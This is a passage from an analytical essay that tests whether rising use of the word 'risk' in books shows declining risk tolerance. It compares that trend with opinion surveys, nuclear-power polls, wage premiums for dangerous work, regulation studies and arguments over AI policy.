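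Sorting articles by package is a better way to find out how people thought about a technology than counting the word "risk", but it doesn't reveal how much danger they would accept. Someone who sees nuclear power as a devil's bargain, for example, might accept the bargain or refuse it.

Gamson and Modigliani treated coverage and opinion as parallel processes, without assuming that one simply caused the other. They used the coverage to help explain several patterns in the polls. Support for nuclear power had started to fall before Three Mile Island and partly recovered once the burst of publicity after the accident died down. More people supported nuclear power in general than would accept a plant in their own community. The relationship between age and support had also changed since 1950.

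The recovery counts against reading a jump in coverage as a lasting fall in tolerance. People may have raised their estimate of the danger while the accident was in the news, then lowered it again. People who support more reactors nationally but oppose one nearby may think an accident is equally likely in both cases, but they would bear much more of the harm from a local one. A newspaper archive could easily contain the same articles about reactor safety whether pollsters asked about general or local support.

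### Using language models to classify stance

Reading millions of articles the way Gamson and Modigliani did would take far too long. Language models can now do much of this work by classifying a passage's stance, meaning whether its author supports something, opposes it or takes no side. Unlike a word count, a model can distinguish a defence of nuclear power from an attack on it.

The instructions matter as much as the model. If a researcher asks only whether a passage is "for or against nuclear power", the answers will combine perceived risk, expected benefits and tolerance. It is better to ask separately how dangerous the author thinks the plant is, what benefits the author expects, and whether the author considers the danger acceptable in return. Given a letter from Anna, the resident who thought an accident fairly likely but still wanted the reactor, a good classifier would record both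 high perceived risk and acceptance. Most passages will answer only one of these questions, so the model must be able to leave answers blank.

Researchers usually test a model by comparing its labels with those of human readers, but a simple agreement rate can be misleading. If 90 per cent of passages take no side, a model that always answers "no side" will agree with the readers 90 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

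kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In this example both agreement figures are 90 per cent, so kappa is 0. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement. The human readers should also label some passages independently, because a model cannot be expected to match a standard on which the readers disagree.

The main problem in measuring a historical trend is that the error rate may change over time. The invented figures below are for passages about technological danger, grouped by whether the author rejects the risk.

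| | 1965 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that really reject the risk | 25% | 25% |
| Share of these that the model finds | 90% | 90% |
| Share of other passages it wrongly labels as rejecting | 10% | 20% |
| Passages the model labels as rejecting | 30% | 37.5% |

Rejection seems to rise by a quarter although nothing has changed. A researcher who tested the model on an equal mixture of passages from both years would find that it was right 86 per cent of the time, and might well consider that good enough. Testing each year separately makes it possible to correct the result:

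true share = (measured share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

For 2005 this is (0.375 − 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.2), which gives the correct 25 per cent.

In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), Naoki Egami and colleagues found that using a model's labels directly in a statistical analysis could produce substantial bias even when 80 to 90 per cent of the labels were right. Their remedy is to have people label a random sample of the documents and use those labels to correct the analysis of the rest. For a study of risk, that sample should include enough passages from every decade and every kind of publication.

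Choosing between models and instructions also gives researchers more ways to find the result they want. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Joachim Baumann and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 models and tested whether the labels led to the same conclusions as human labels. Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about one hypothesis in three, and labels from small models for about half. Current models should make fewer mistakes, but a researcher can still try ten versions of the instructions and report the one with the steepest trend. Researchers would prevent this by settling on the instructions using a separate set of passages before seeing any dates.

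A model can also misjudge historical passages because it has learned what happened later. A 1950s engineer who recommended asbestos to protect a school from fire may not have known that it posed a serious health risk, but a model that associates asbestos with cancer could label him as willing to accept that risk. Human readers can make the same mistake. Researchers can test for this by replacing "asbestos" with an invented name and checking whether the labels change. If they do, the labels partly reflect what people learned about asbestos later, and the researchers should rewrite the instructions to ask only about dangers the author mentions.

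## Comparing word trends with surveys and behaviour

If people in the West have become much less tolerant of technological risk since the 1960s, they should have given increasingly cautious answers to the same survey question, workers should have wanted more money for dangerous jobs, and governments should have tightened the rules on most hazards. The timing of these changes can be compared with word counts, in which "risk" rose fastest from about 1970 and the decline in progress words that Burn-Murdoch reports began in the 1960s.

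### Opinions about science

The longest American series that weighs the benefits of science against its harms began in 1979. Interviewers said that research had produced both benefits and harmful results, then asked whether, on balance, the benefits had outweighed the harmful results or the harmful results had been greater. The National Science Board's *Public assessment of benefits and harms of scientific research* (2020) lists 18 sets of answers, including these:

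| | 1979 | 1985 | 2004 | 2006 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits greater | 70% | 69% | 79% | 70% | 74% |
| About equal | 13% | 4% | 3% | 17% | 10% |
| Harms greater | 11% | 19% | 13% | 6% | 10% |

The share who thought the benefits were greater stayed between 68 and 79 per cent for almost forty years and was slightly higher at the end than at the beginning. The word "risk" quickly became more common in books during at least the first half of that period.

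Even the largest movement in the series may not reflect a change in opinion. Between 2004 and 2006 the share choosing benefits fell by nine percentage points, but the share choosing harms also halved. The question had moved from a University of Michigan survey to the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American adults. The latter's codebook entry for the question, *scibnfts*, shows that interviewers recorded "about equal" only if respondents volunteered it. A small difference between the surveys in how readily interviewers accepted that answer could have lowered both other shares.

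The question is a limited test of Burn-Murdoch's claim. It was first asked in 1979, so it would miss any loss of confidence in the late 1960s or early 1970s, and the codebook lists no use of it after 2018. It also measures how people judge the results of science so far, rather than how much danger they would accept from the next technology.

Answers to another question give more support to the idea of growing unease. In 1992, 38 per cent of Americans agreed that "science makes our way of life change too fast", according to *Science and Technology*, a report from NCSES, the US government's centre for science statistics. The figure was 33 per cent in 2004, 52 per cent in 2014 and 47 per cent in 2022. But the share who expected science and technology to bring more opportunities for the next generation also rose, from 82 to 88 per cent. Many people evidently became uneasy about the pace of change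 but remained hopeful about its results.

*Americans' Evolving Views on Science* (NORC, 2025) reports that only 29 per cent agreed with the "too fast" statement in September 2025. NORC, which runs the General Social Survey, interprets the drop as growing comfort with scientific change, but the other results make that doubtful. Agreement that the government should fund research without immediate benefits also fell, from 88 per cent in 2022 to 77 per cent, as did agreement that scientists pry into things they should leave alone. All three figures would fall if respondents had simply become less inclined to agree with statements. The survey method could have contributed, because people tend to agree more readily with an interviewer than with a screen, and 94 per cent of the 2025 respondents answered online. However, some respondents also answered online in 2022, so the change of method may not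 explain the whole 18-point drop for "too fast".

Unease about the pace of science is also older than the supposed turn against progress. The Michigan Daily's *Americans View Science Favorably* describes a survey for the National Association of Science Writers, probably from the late 1950s. Most Americans felt that science was changing life too fast but also making it easier. The article gives no percentages, so this is a weak baseline, but it shows that people expressed such worries when "risk" was much rarer in print than it is now.

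The COVID-19 pandemic brought a sharper change, mostly among Republicans. Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans’ views on the impact of science on society*, report that 73 per cent of Americans thought science had had a mostly positive effect in 2019, 57 per cent in 2023 and 61 per cent in October 2025. Republicans were 19 points less positive than in 2019. The gap between the parties had never exceeded seven points in the Pew Research Center's surveys before the pandemic, and it is now 25. Quarrels over lockdowns and vaccines are a more likely explanation for such a partisan change than a general fall in risk tolerance, since many of the people who lost confidence in science during the pandemic had objected to precautions.

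### European surveys

Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, has covered science since the late 1970s. Vence's *Public View of Science in EU* reports that 77 per cent of EU citizens in the 2013 survey thought science and technology were good for society. The European Commission's *European citizens’ knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025) reports that 83 per cent saw the overall influence of science and technology as positive in autumn 2024, down three points from 2021.

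The same people had reservations. In 2024, 63 per cent agreed that science makes life change too fast, up six percentage points since 2021, and 54 per cent wanted government to regulate science and technology tightly, up four points. The European Commission advises caution about these comparisons because the pandemic forced interviewers in many countries to use online questionnaires in 2021. Eleven of the countries changed method completely between the two surveys. Longer comparisons are also harder to make because a question about whether particular technologies would improve life offered four possible answers in 2010 and six in 2021, according to a footnote to a Commission infographic.

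European opinion has also differed widely between technologies. According to Times Higher Education's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005*, an extract from a Eurobarometer report, optimism about biotechnology fell steeply from 1991 to 1999 but had returned to its 1991 level by 2005. Between 2002 and 2005 people became more optimistic about nanotechnology, and those who expected it to improve life outnumbered pessimists by eight to one. Nuclear power still had more pessimists than optimists, although the gap had narrowed.

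The answers about gene therapy come unusually close to measuring risk tolerance. Europeans considered it a risk to society but supported it anyway, because they thought it useful and morally acceptable. A count of the word "risk" in articles about gene therapy would have picked up only the perceived risk, not the support.

The Lloyd's Register Foundation World Risk Poll covers far more of the world. Gallup runs it for the foundation, a British safety charity, and interviewed about 150,000 people in 142 countries for the first poll in 2019. Interviewers ask people how worried they are about being harmed by things such as food, work and severe weather, and whether they have recently experienced such harm. Researchers can therefore compare worry with experience, which they cannot do with word counts alone. In 2019, interviewers also asked whether the word "risk" made people think more of opportunity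 or of danger. Danger was the more common answer worldwide, but the balance varied between countries, so the same frequency of "risk" may not indicate the same attitude everywhere. The poll is of little use as a historical source because it began about half a century after the period in dispute.

### Nuclear power

Opinion about nuclear power has moved much more than opinion about science, and in both directions. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S* reports that 57 per cent of Americans favoured its use in 1994. They were evenly divided in 2001, and 62 per cent were in favour in 2010. A majority was opposed in 2016, but 61 per cent were in favour in March 2025. The apparent trend therefore depends on the years chosen, since support fell sharply between 2010 and 2016 but was slightly higher in 2025 than in 1994.

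A nearly identical question has been asked since 1983. The *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) reports that the share in favour of nuclear energy rose from about half that year to 77 per cent in May 2026.

| Question | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Favour the use of nuclear energy (Gallup) | 57% in 1994, 62% in 2010 | 61% in 2025 |
| Favour the use of nuclear energy (Bisconti) | About half in 1983 | 77% in 2026 |
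| Want more emphasis on nuclear power (Gallup) | 37% in 2013, 32% in 2019 | 46% in 2026 |
| Favour a nuclear plant in their area (Gallup) | 34% in 2001, 40% in 2007 | 45% in 2026 |

Measured support for nuclear energy depends heavily on who asks and how. In 2025 Bisconti found 72 per cent in favour, 11 points more than Gallup. Her respondents belong to an online panel and all of them took a side, whereas 4 per cent of Gallup's did not. Leaving those people out would raise Gallup's figure only to 64 per cent. Bisconti's report also includes advice on winning over undecided people, so readers may reasonably prefer Gallup's figures for levels of support. *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear support* (ANS Nuclear Cafe, 2025), published on the American Nuclear Society's news site, found that four surveys showed the same recent direction but sometimes differed widely in the details.

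Wording matters even more for local nuclear plants. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Americans opposed building one in their area in March 2026. Two months later, 70 per cent of Bisconti's respondents said it would be acceptable to add a small modular reactor, a compact new design, next to the nearest existing plant, which for many of them may be hundreds of miles away.

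The recovery since 2016 is hard to reconcile with a steady decline in tolerance, but it is not clear evidence that tolerance rose. Gallup has found that Americans tend to favour nuclear energy more when oil prices are high, which suggests a change in the expected benefit. ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026) reports that concerns about health, safety and waste have generally eased since 2018, which suggests a change in perceived risk. ecoAmerica is an advocacy group, but its finding is consistent with the other polls. None of these surveys measures how large a chance of an accident people would accept.

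In a 2025 test, Bisconti's firm showed people a graph comparing how much of their maximum output different kinds of power plant produce over a year. Nuclear plants produced by far the largest share. After people saw the graph, the proportion strongly in favour of nuclear energy rose from 29 to 44 per cent, and opposition fell from 28 to 15 per cent, although the graph contained nothing about accidents. Some people may have guessed which answer the researchers wanted, and the test had no comparison group. But if even half of the effect was real, learning about a benefit changed more minds in a few minutes than many years of news had.

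Text and opinion also moved at different times. The nuclear topic that Li and colleagues found near the word "risk" peaked around 1985, but Gallup's only majority against nuclear energy came in 2016, when natural gas was cheap. A researcher who used the text to date the low point of American support would have placed it about 30 years too early.

### How willing people say they are to take risks

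The German Socio-Economic Panel interviews the same people year after year. Since 2004 it has asked them to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 (not at all willing) to 10 (very willing). In *Individual Risk Attitudes* (2011), the economist Thomas Dohmen and colleagues tested whether such ratings predict behaviour by giving 450 German adults a series of choices between a lottery and a certain payment, with real money at stake. Those who had rated themselves as more willing to take risks chose the lottery more often.

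Older people give lower ratings, but this could have two causes. Ageing may make people more cautious, or people born earlier may always have been more cautious. The year of the survey matters too, and the three are tied together:

year of survey = year of birth + age

Suppose a woman born in 1964 rates her willingness to take risks as 6 in 2004, at age 40, and as 5 in 2024, at age 60. She may have changed because she got older or because the times changed. Comparing her with someone who is 40 in 2024 does not show which, because that person was born twenty years later. No statistical method can separate the effects of age, survey year and birth year without a further assumption.

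Using German and Dutch data, Dohmen and colleagues found in *Risk Attitudes Across the Life Course* (2017) that willingness to take risks declines steadily until about the age of 65 and more slowly after that. They assumed that the calendar year affects this willingness only through conditions they could measure, such as economic growth. Ageing alone can therefore make a society more cautious, though the effect on the average is small. If people under 60 rated their willingness at 5 on average and older people at 4, the average would fall only from 4.8 to 4.7 as the older group grew from 20 to 30 per cent of adults.

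Economic shocks also affect risk tolerance. Dohmen, Hartmut Lehmann and Norberto Pignatti found in 2016 that willingness to take risks had fallen in both Germany and Ukraine during the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. In *Depression Babies* (2011), Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel used American surveys from 1960 to 2007 and found that people who had lived through poor stock market returns were less willing to take financial risks, even decades later. Recent returns had a stronger effect than distant ones. By this reasoning, the Great Depression should have made many American adults of the 1950s and 1960s somewhat more cautious with money, though Burn-Murdoch's argument treats that period as bolder than the present. Slow growth also seems to make people cautious in these studies, which reverses part of his argument.

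The German question has an advantage over the other measures because it is about willingness to take risks rather than about a danger or a benefit. But it has a serious weakness for comparisons over time, because people may rate themselves against those around them. If everyone became equally more cautious, a person of average boldness might still answer 5, and the results would not show the change. The question is also about risk in general, while attitudes can differ from one risk to another, so someone who loves motorcycles may still object to a nuclear reactor.

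### What dangerous jobs pay

Wages provide evidence from before most of these surveys began. If two jobs differ only in danger, the more dangerous one should pay more, because otherwise few people would take it. Economists use the difference to estimate the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount a large group of people would need in return for small added risks that add up to one expected death, not the amount one person would accept for certain death. This estimate is a revealed preference, an attitude inferred from what people do or pay.

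Costa and Kahn (2003), in *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980*, made the first nationwide American estimates for more than one date. They combined census data on wages with government figures on workplace deaths in each industry, and fitted an equation of this form:

hourly wage = b × f + effects of age, education, race, state and so on

Here f is the number of deaths per million hours worked in the person's industry, and b is the extra hourly pay that goes with one more death per million hours. In 1940, b was $0.996 (in 1990 dollars) for men aged 18 to 30 with some high school education or a diploma.

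Suppose two factories differ by 0.1 deaths per million hours. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year in the more dangerous one runs an added risk of

0.1 × 2,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1 in 5,000

The extra pay is 0.1 × $0.996, or about 10 cents an hour, which comes to $199 a year. Among 5,000 such workers, the added risk would cause an average of one more death a year. Together they would receive about $996,000 for taking that risk, which is the value of a statistical life for this group. By 1980, b had risen to 5.347, so workers received an extra $1,069 a year for the same added risk, and the value of a statistical life was $5.3 million.

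Costa and Kahn also fitted the equation with the extra pay expressed as a proportion of the wage. The table gives the range of their estimates for different groups of workers, then the proportional premium for the young men in the example.

| | Value of a statistical life (millions of 1990 dollars) | Extra pay for an added yearly risk of 1 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 0.7–1.0 | 2.2% |
| 1950 | 1.1–1.8 | 2.0% |
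| 1960 | 1.1–2.1 | 1.9% |
| 1970 | 2.8–4.9 | 2.7% |
| 1980 | 4.1–5.3 | 4.4% |

The value in dollars increased four- or fivefold over forty years. Relative to the worker's wage, the premium hardly changed until 1960 and then roughly doubled by 1980. The later increase fits a growing dislike of risk in the 1970s, when the use of the word "risk" was rising fastest. But the margins of error are wide enough that the difference between 2.2 and 4.4 per cent could be due to chance. Costa and Kahn also mention that a 1970s change in how firms reported deaths may have made the 1980 figure too high.

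The method has other weaknesses. It works only if workers know how dangerous their jobs are, so a premium could rise because they learned about a danger rather than because they became less willing to face it. People who mind danger least tend to take the dangerous jobs, which makes the estimates too low for the population as a whole. Dangerous jobs also cause more injuries, and part of the extra pay compensates for those. When Costa and Kahn allowed for injuries in their 1980 data, one of their estimates fell by about a quarter. They studied full-time male workers and could not find comparable figures for deaths by industry after 1980.

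### Why a higher price need not mean a change in taste

Workers could ask for more money to accept a risk because they had become more timid or because they had become richer. People tend to want more safety as they get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and their lives contain more of the things that money buys.

A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Let w be a person's income and u(w) the satisfaction they get from it, with a satisfaction of zero if they die. Accepting a small extra risk of death Δp costs them about Δp × u(w) in expected satisfaction. An additional income of Δw brings them about Δw × u′(w), where u′(w) is the satisfaction from one more dollar. The two balance when

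Δw ÷ Δp = u(w) ÷ u′(w)

The left side is the value of a statistical life. Suppose satisfaction, u(w), is the natural logarithm of income, w, measured in multiples of the income at which life would be barely worth living. Then u′(w) is 1 ÷ w, and the value of a statistical life is w × ln(w).

The value is 5 × 1.61, or about 8, for someone with 5 times the minimum income, and 10 × 2.30, or about 23, for someone with 10 times the minimum. It almost triples when income doubles, although the formula for satisfaction, which represents the person's taste, has not changed.

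Costa and Kahn found a similar relationship. They estimate that the value of life rose by 1.5 to 1.7 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in national income per head. At the lower rate, doubling income would multiply the value by about 2.8 (2^1.5). They suggest that, apart from higher pay, the value rose because a young man who died at work in 1980 lost a longer and probably more enjoyable retirement than he would have in 1900. The chance of dying within a year at age 65 fell from 4 per cent in 1900 to 2 per cent in 1980.

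Rising incomes could therefore make workers more cautious even in a society enthusiastic about new machines. But they may not explain the whole rise in the value of life. In most of the reviews that Costa and Kahn cite, which combine results from many studies, the value of life rises by only 0.4 to 1.0 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in income. American income per head grew roughly 2.6-fold between 1940 and 1980. At a rate of 0.5, that growth would have multiplied the value of life by only 1.6, leaving most of the increase unexplained. Costa and Kahn's own higher rate cannot show that income explains the rest, because it comes from comparing five census years in which incomes and the value of life both rose. Any change in taste over the same decades would have made the rate look higher.

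### Accident rates

As the pay for dangerous work rose, the work became safer. Costa and Kahn calculate that deaths at work fell by 0.08 per million hours between 1940 and 1980, which is about 16 fewer deaths a year for every 100,000 full-time workers. Between 82 and 100 per cent of the improvement took place within industries rather than through workers moving to safer ones. Death rates in mining and construction were 6 to 10 times as high as in manufacturing in 1940, but only 2 to 3 times as high by 1980.

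Jobs became safer while the pay premium for risky work rose. If better machinery had simply made safety cheaper to provide, the premium should have fallen, because workers would have needed less persuasion to accept the remaining risks. Costa and Kahn conclude that workers wanted more safety than before.

The timing of the fall in workplace deaths fits poorly with Burn-Murdoch's argument and suggests that a society can cut risks without writing much about them. Roughly 90 per cent of the fall came before 1960, while progress words were still common and "risk" was still fairly rare, and before the 1970 law that greatly expanded federal inspection of workplaces. Americans in the 1940s and 1950s seem to have reduced danger at work faster than any later generation, while their economy was growing quickly.

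Accident rates alone are poor evidence of risk tolerance, because they may fall as a result of better medicine or stronger steel. They can also hide how people use the added safety. According to the US government's road safety agency, deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from about 5.5 in 1966 to about 1.3 in 2023. Over the same period, Americans came to drive about three and a half times as many miles a year, so annual deaths fell by only about a fifth, from 51,000 to 41,000. The rate per mile would therefore suggest much more caution than the total number of deaths would.

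### Laws on risk in the United States and Europe

Some scholars infer a broad shift of attitude from the history of regulation. According to The Regulatory Review, a website on regulatory policy, American standards for health, safety and the environment tended to be stricter and more precautionary than European ones from 1960 until around 1990, but European standards have tended to be stricter since. Examples include pesticides, car emissions and the approval of new drugs.

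Examples can mislead if researchers choose the most famous disputes. For *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) therefore collected lists of risks from earlier research, merged duplicates, and drew a random sample of 100 from the 2,878 risks that remained. They removed only a few items, such as the risk that a friend will not appreciate a gift.

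For each of the 100 risks, two researchers compared American and European rules in every year from 1970 to 2004. They scored each year +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was stricter, and 0 if the rules were equally strict or the researchers could not tell. They weighted the scores by how confident they were in them.

The average over the whole period was almost exactly zero. Europe did become relatively stricter after about 1990, but only slightly. Between the first five years and the last five, the weighted average rose by 0.06 on a scale from −1 to +1. If 3 of the 100 risks had switched from stricter American rules to stricter European ones, and nothing else had changed, the effect would have been the same. The individual risks followed very different paths:

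| Pattern, 1970–2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| One side always stricter (Europe 11, United States 9) | 20 |
| Europe became relatively stricter | 21 |
| The United States became relatively stricter | 14 |
| Back and forth, or another complex pattern | 12 |

The first row includes 12 risks for which Hammitt and colleagues found no rules. They were surprised to find signs that American regulation grew stricter in the 1980s, because the Reagan administration generally opposed new regulation. A later book on the same subject reached a similar conclusion. Fabry and Garbasso (2014), in *The Reality of Precaution*, summarize the book as showing that each side applies precaution occasionally and selectively, to different risks.

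The study is strong evidence against the idea that Europe as a whole turned cautious while America stayed bold. It is much weaker evidence about whether the West as a whole became more cautious, because the scores only compare Europe with America. If both had doubled the strictness of every rule in the same year, every score would have stayed the same. The study also shows that general national attitudes to risk cannot explain most of the differences between Europe and America, since a general European fear of technology should have pushed most of the scores in the same direction.

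The study also gives every risk the same weight, so a rule about a minor leisure hazard counts as much as one about air pollution. It compares laws as written and ignores enforcement. European rules were harder to find than American ones, and rules from the 1970s were harder to find than recent ones.

Laws also reflect much besides public attitudes. The Scholars Strategy Network, an association of academics who write for policymakers, explains the change around 1990 mainly by politics and procedure. American environmental debates became more partisan, and Republicans turned against regulation after winning Congress. The European Union admitted Sweden, Finland and Austria, which favoured stricter environmental rules. American agencies increasingly had to present very strong scientific proof of harm before they could act, while the EU's precautionary principle let officials act on weaker evidence.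 All of this could have happened without ordinary Americans becoming more willing to take risks or ordinary Europeans becoming less willing. Companies also lobby over regulation, sometimes for strict rules that their competitors would struggle to meet.

### Where the evidence agrees and disagrees

The table sets these sources beside the text record. The last column gives the main conflict between each source and the others.

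| Evidence | Period | Direction | Technology | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in books | 1950s onwards | "Risk" up about fourfold, "danger" and "fear" down, progress words down about a quarter | Mostly disease and medicine | The rise in "risk" came after most of the fall in workplace deaths |
| US surveys on science | 1979–2025 | Benefits against harms stable to 2018; "too fast" up until 2014; a partisan drop after 2019 | Science in general | No lasting loss of confidence while "risk" was rising fastest |
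| European surveys | 1991–2024 | Mostly positive, with more demand for regulation since 2021 | Biotechnology fell and recovered; nuclear power less popular than nanotechnology | Opinion moved separately for each technology |
| Surveys on nuclear power | 1983–2026 | Down and up, now near record support | Nuclear energy | Support recovered, and its low point came decades after the peak in writing about nuclear risk |
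| Self-rated risk-taking | 2004 onwards | Lower with age and in recessions | None in particular | Slow growth comes before caution, not only after it |
| Pay for dangerous work | 1940–1980 | Price of risk up four- or fivefold | Industrial jobs | Rising incomes could explain much of the increase without any loss of faith in progress |
| Deaths at work | 1940–1980 | Down, mostly before 1960 | Industrial jobs | Safety improved fastest when writing about risk was less common |
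| US and European law | 1970–2004 | Slight relative shift towards European strictness after 1990 | 100 varied risks | Different risks moved in different directions, and the scores cannot show a shift common to both sides |

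## Judging arguments about AI policy that rest on word trends

Burn-Murdoch ended his column by urging advocates of innovation and growth to "defeat the doomers". He did not mention AI, though critics of AI warnings were already calling the people who issue them "doomers". Other writers and politicians do argue that governments should regulate AI lightly because society has become too cautious, but they seldom offer any measurement of that trend.

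### Who uses the premise

In *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, writes that democratic societies have become more risk averse over the last thirty years and tend to see danger where there is none. He compares fears about AI to the seventeenth-century fear of witches. He gives no evidence for the trend, and Burn-Murdoch's decline in progress words starts about thirty years earlier.

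US Vice President JD Vance made a narrower version of this argument to heads of state at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. He said that such conferences often respond to new technology by being "too self-conscious, too risk averse", and that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). The Spectator's *Read* highlights his line that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Vance was criticizing officials and did not claim that the public had changed. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech for rejecting "European-style, risk-averse" regulation. The random sample of 100 risks that Hammitt and colleagues studied showed almost no overall difference in strictness between Europe and the United States, but it ended in 2004,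 long before the EU's AI Act.

*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) documents alarm about AI with headlines and quotations, including a Time cover that read "THE END OF HUMANITY". It uses "technopanic" for an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology, which includes justified alarm as well as unjustified, and it acknowledges that AI can pose real threats. The examples establish that frightening statements reached prominent publications in 2023. Showing that society had become more fearful would require comparing the amount of alarmed coverage AI received with the amount earlier technologies received.

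Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, is more conciliatory. In *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, published by The Roots of Progress, he agrees that people have become much more cautious and calls part of the change rational, since the first cars had no seat belts and many early X-ray technicians lost their hands to radiation damage. He thinks concern for safety has since become an obsession in some fields, but he wants to reform safety culture rather than abolish it. He urges supporters of AI to help make AI safe.

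Two papers from 2026 use the sociologist Stanley Cohen's theory of moral panics, which describes how authorities and the media come to treat some group or behaviour as a threat to society's values. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies it to novels, comic books, radio and video games, and sums up the pattern as "We marvel, then we fear, then we regulate." If this cycle returns with every new technology, it can explain worry about AI without a long-term rise in caution. Crawford's history is consistent with this. In the 1820s, Britain was enthusiastic enough about progress to put up a statue to James Watt, yet proposals for passenger railways met enormous opposition.

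*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that the AI panic breaks Cohen's pattern because its main promoters are the heads, chief scientists and investors of leading AI companies. But Weiss-Blatt and colleagues begin their list of extreme rhetoric with the heads of safety organizations, an editor, a historian and a newspaper columnist, none of whom runs such a company. To settle this disagreement about who is spreading the alarm, researchers counting the word "risk" would also need a record of who wrote each text.

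| Source | Claim about caution or alarm | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Burn-Murdoch | Rising in the West since the 1960s | Word counts |
| Lewis at CSIS | Rising in democracies for thirty years | None |
| Vance in Roll Call | Too common at technology conferences | None |
| Weiss-Blatt and colleagues | Extreme rhetoric about AI rose in 2023 | Headlines and quotations |
| Crawford in The Roots of Progress | Rising, especially in the twentieth century | Historical examples |
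| *Law Proofing the Future* | Returns with each new technology | Historical examples |

### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the case for looser rules has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People in the West have become more cautious about technology.
2. They are now more cautious than the dangers justify.
3. Worry about AI is an example of this excessive caution.
4. Governments should therefore have looser rules on AI.

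Word counts bear only on the first premise, and they measure attention to danger more directly than they measure caution.

The second premise requires comparing people's caution with the real dangers and benefits. Crawford explains why caution could rise without becoming excessive. When cholera or a mine collapse could kill someone at any time, a new hazard made less difference to their prospects. If a technology adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, someone who could otherwise expect to live another 20 years loses about a week of life on average. Someone with 50 years left loses about 18 days, and so has good reason to ask for more safety.

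Crawford also believes that safety rules have stunted nuclear power and delayed lifesaving treatments. His examples could support the second premise if they included numbers, such as how many patients died waiting for a drug and how many were saved from a harmful one by testing, but he gives no such numbers.

The evidence for the third premise is mixed. *Conditional Values* (2026), which analyses early World Values Survey data from 24 countries, reports that general optimism about science and technology was the strongest and most consistent predictor of whether people thought AI was good for humanity. This suggests that worry about AI is linked to a broader attitude. But AI is itself a technology, so the two questions partly measure the same thing. A link between attitudes at one point in time also does not show that a change in one caused a change in the other.

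American trends fit the premise poorly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that in Pew's surveys, people more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those more excited than concerned by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in June 2026. Over much the same period, support for nuclear power rose to near its record. If a general fear of technology were growing, that support should have fallen. The political pattern doesn't fit either, because confidence in science fell mainly among Republicans after 2019, but Democrats are now somewhat more worried about AI.

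People can also accept the first two premises and reject the third. (Roughly) Daily's *Look before you ere you leap* reprints a reply to Vance in which the journalist Robert Wright quotes the AI researcher Rob Miles. Miles thought the government had finally taken the right approach to an emerging technology, but had done so for "basically the only technology where that's actually a terrible idea". He may be wrong about AI, but evidence that people worry too much about gene therapy or reactors would not refute him.

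The conclusion does not follow even if all three premises are true, because the public can be too worried about AI in a country that has hardly any rules on it. Whether a rule should be looser depends on its costs and the harm it prevents. Lewis estimates the costs by claiming that EU regulation slowed the spread of digital technology and held French and German growth to a quarter of the American and Chinese rate. But China has grown far faster than the United States, so French and German growth cannot be a quarter of both rates. He also doesn't separate regulation from other causes of slow growth, such as ageing populations. A better estimate would compare similar companies just above and just below the size at which a particular rule applies.

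### When a general bias would matter

A defender of the argument can drop the claim about AI rules and make a more modest one. If people become alarmed about almost every new technology, their alarm about AI is weak evidence that AI is dangerous. This reasoning is sound, but it depends on how often people are alarmed by harmless technologies and how often they miss harmful ones.

The figures below are invented, and they assume that one new technology in ten turns out to be seriously harmful.

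| | 1960s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful technologies that cause alarm | 50% | 80% |
| Harmless technologies that cause alarm | 20% | 40% |
| All technologies that cause alarm | 23% | 44% |
| Chance that a technology causing alarm is harmful | 22% | 18% |

Alarm and the rate of false alarms both almost double, but alarm remains nearly as good a warning as before because people also notice more of the real dangers. If they had still noticed only half of the harmful technologies in the 2000s, the last figure would have fallen to 12 per cent, which would be a good reason to discount public worry. A word count could at best detect the rise in the third row, which is similar in both cases.

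Discounting alarm entirely would return the estimated chance that AI is harmful to the starting figure of 10 per cent, not to zero. Evidence from other sources, such as tests of what AI models can do, would keep its full weight.

To test for such a bias, a researcher could draw a random sample of technologies from each decade, much as Hammitt and colleagues sampled risks. The researcher could then compare what people predicted about each technology when it was new with the harm that followed. If the bias were growing, the rate of false alarms would rise without a matching fall in missed dangers.

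In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, Lewis instead lists predicted catastrophes that did not happen, including 1960s predictions of famine and early-1970s predictions of overpopulation. He chose cases in which people worried too much, so the list would look the same whether such cases were typical or rare. A complete list would also include smoking and indoor radon, which people worried about too little for decades.

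At least one of the failed predictions he cites was closer to the truth than he suggests. He contrasts a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions with the 7 million deaths from COVID-19. That is roughly the number that governments officially reported, but the World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone.

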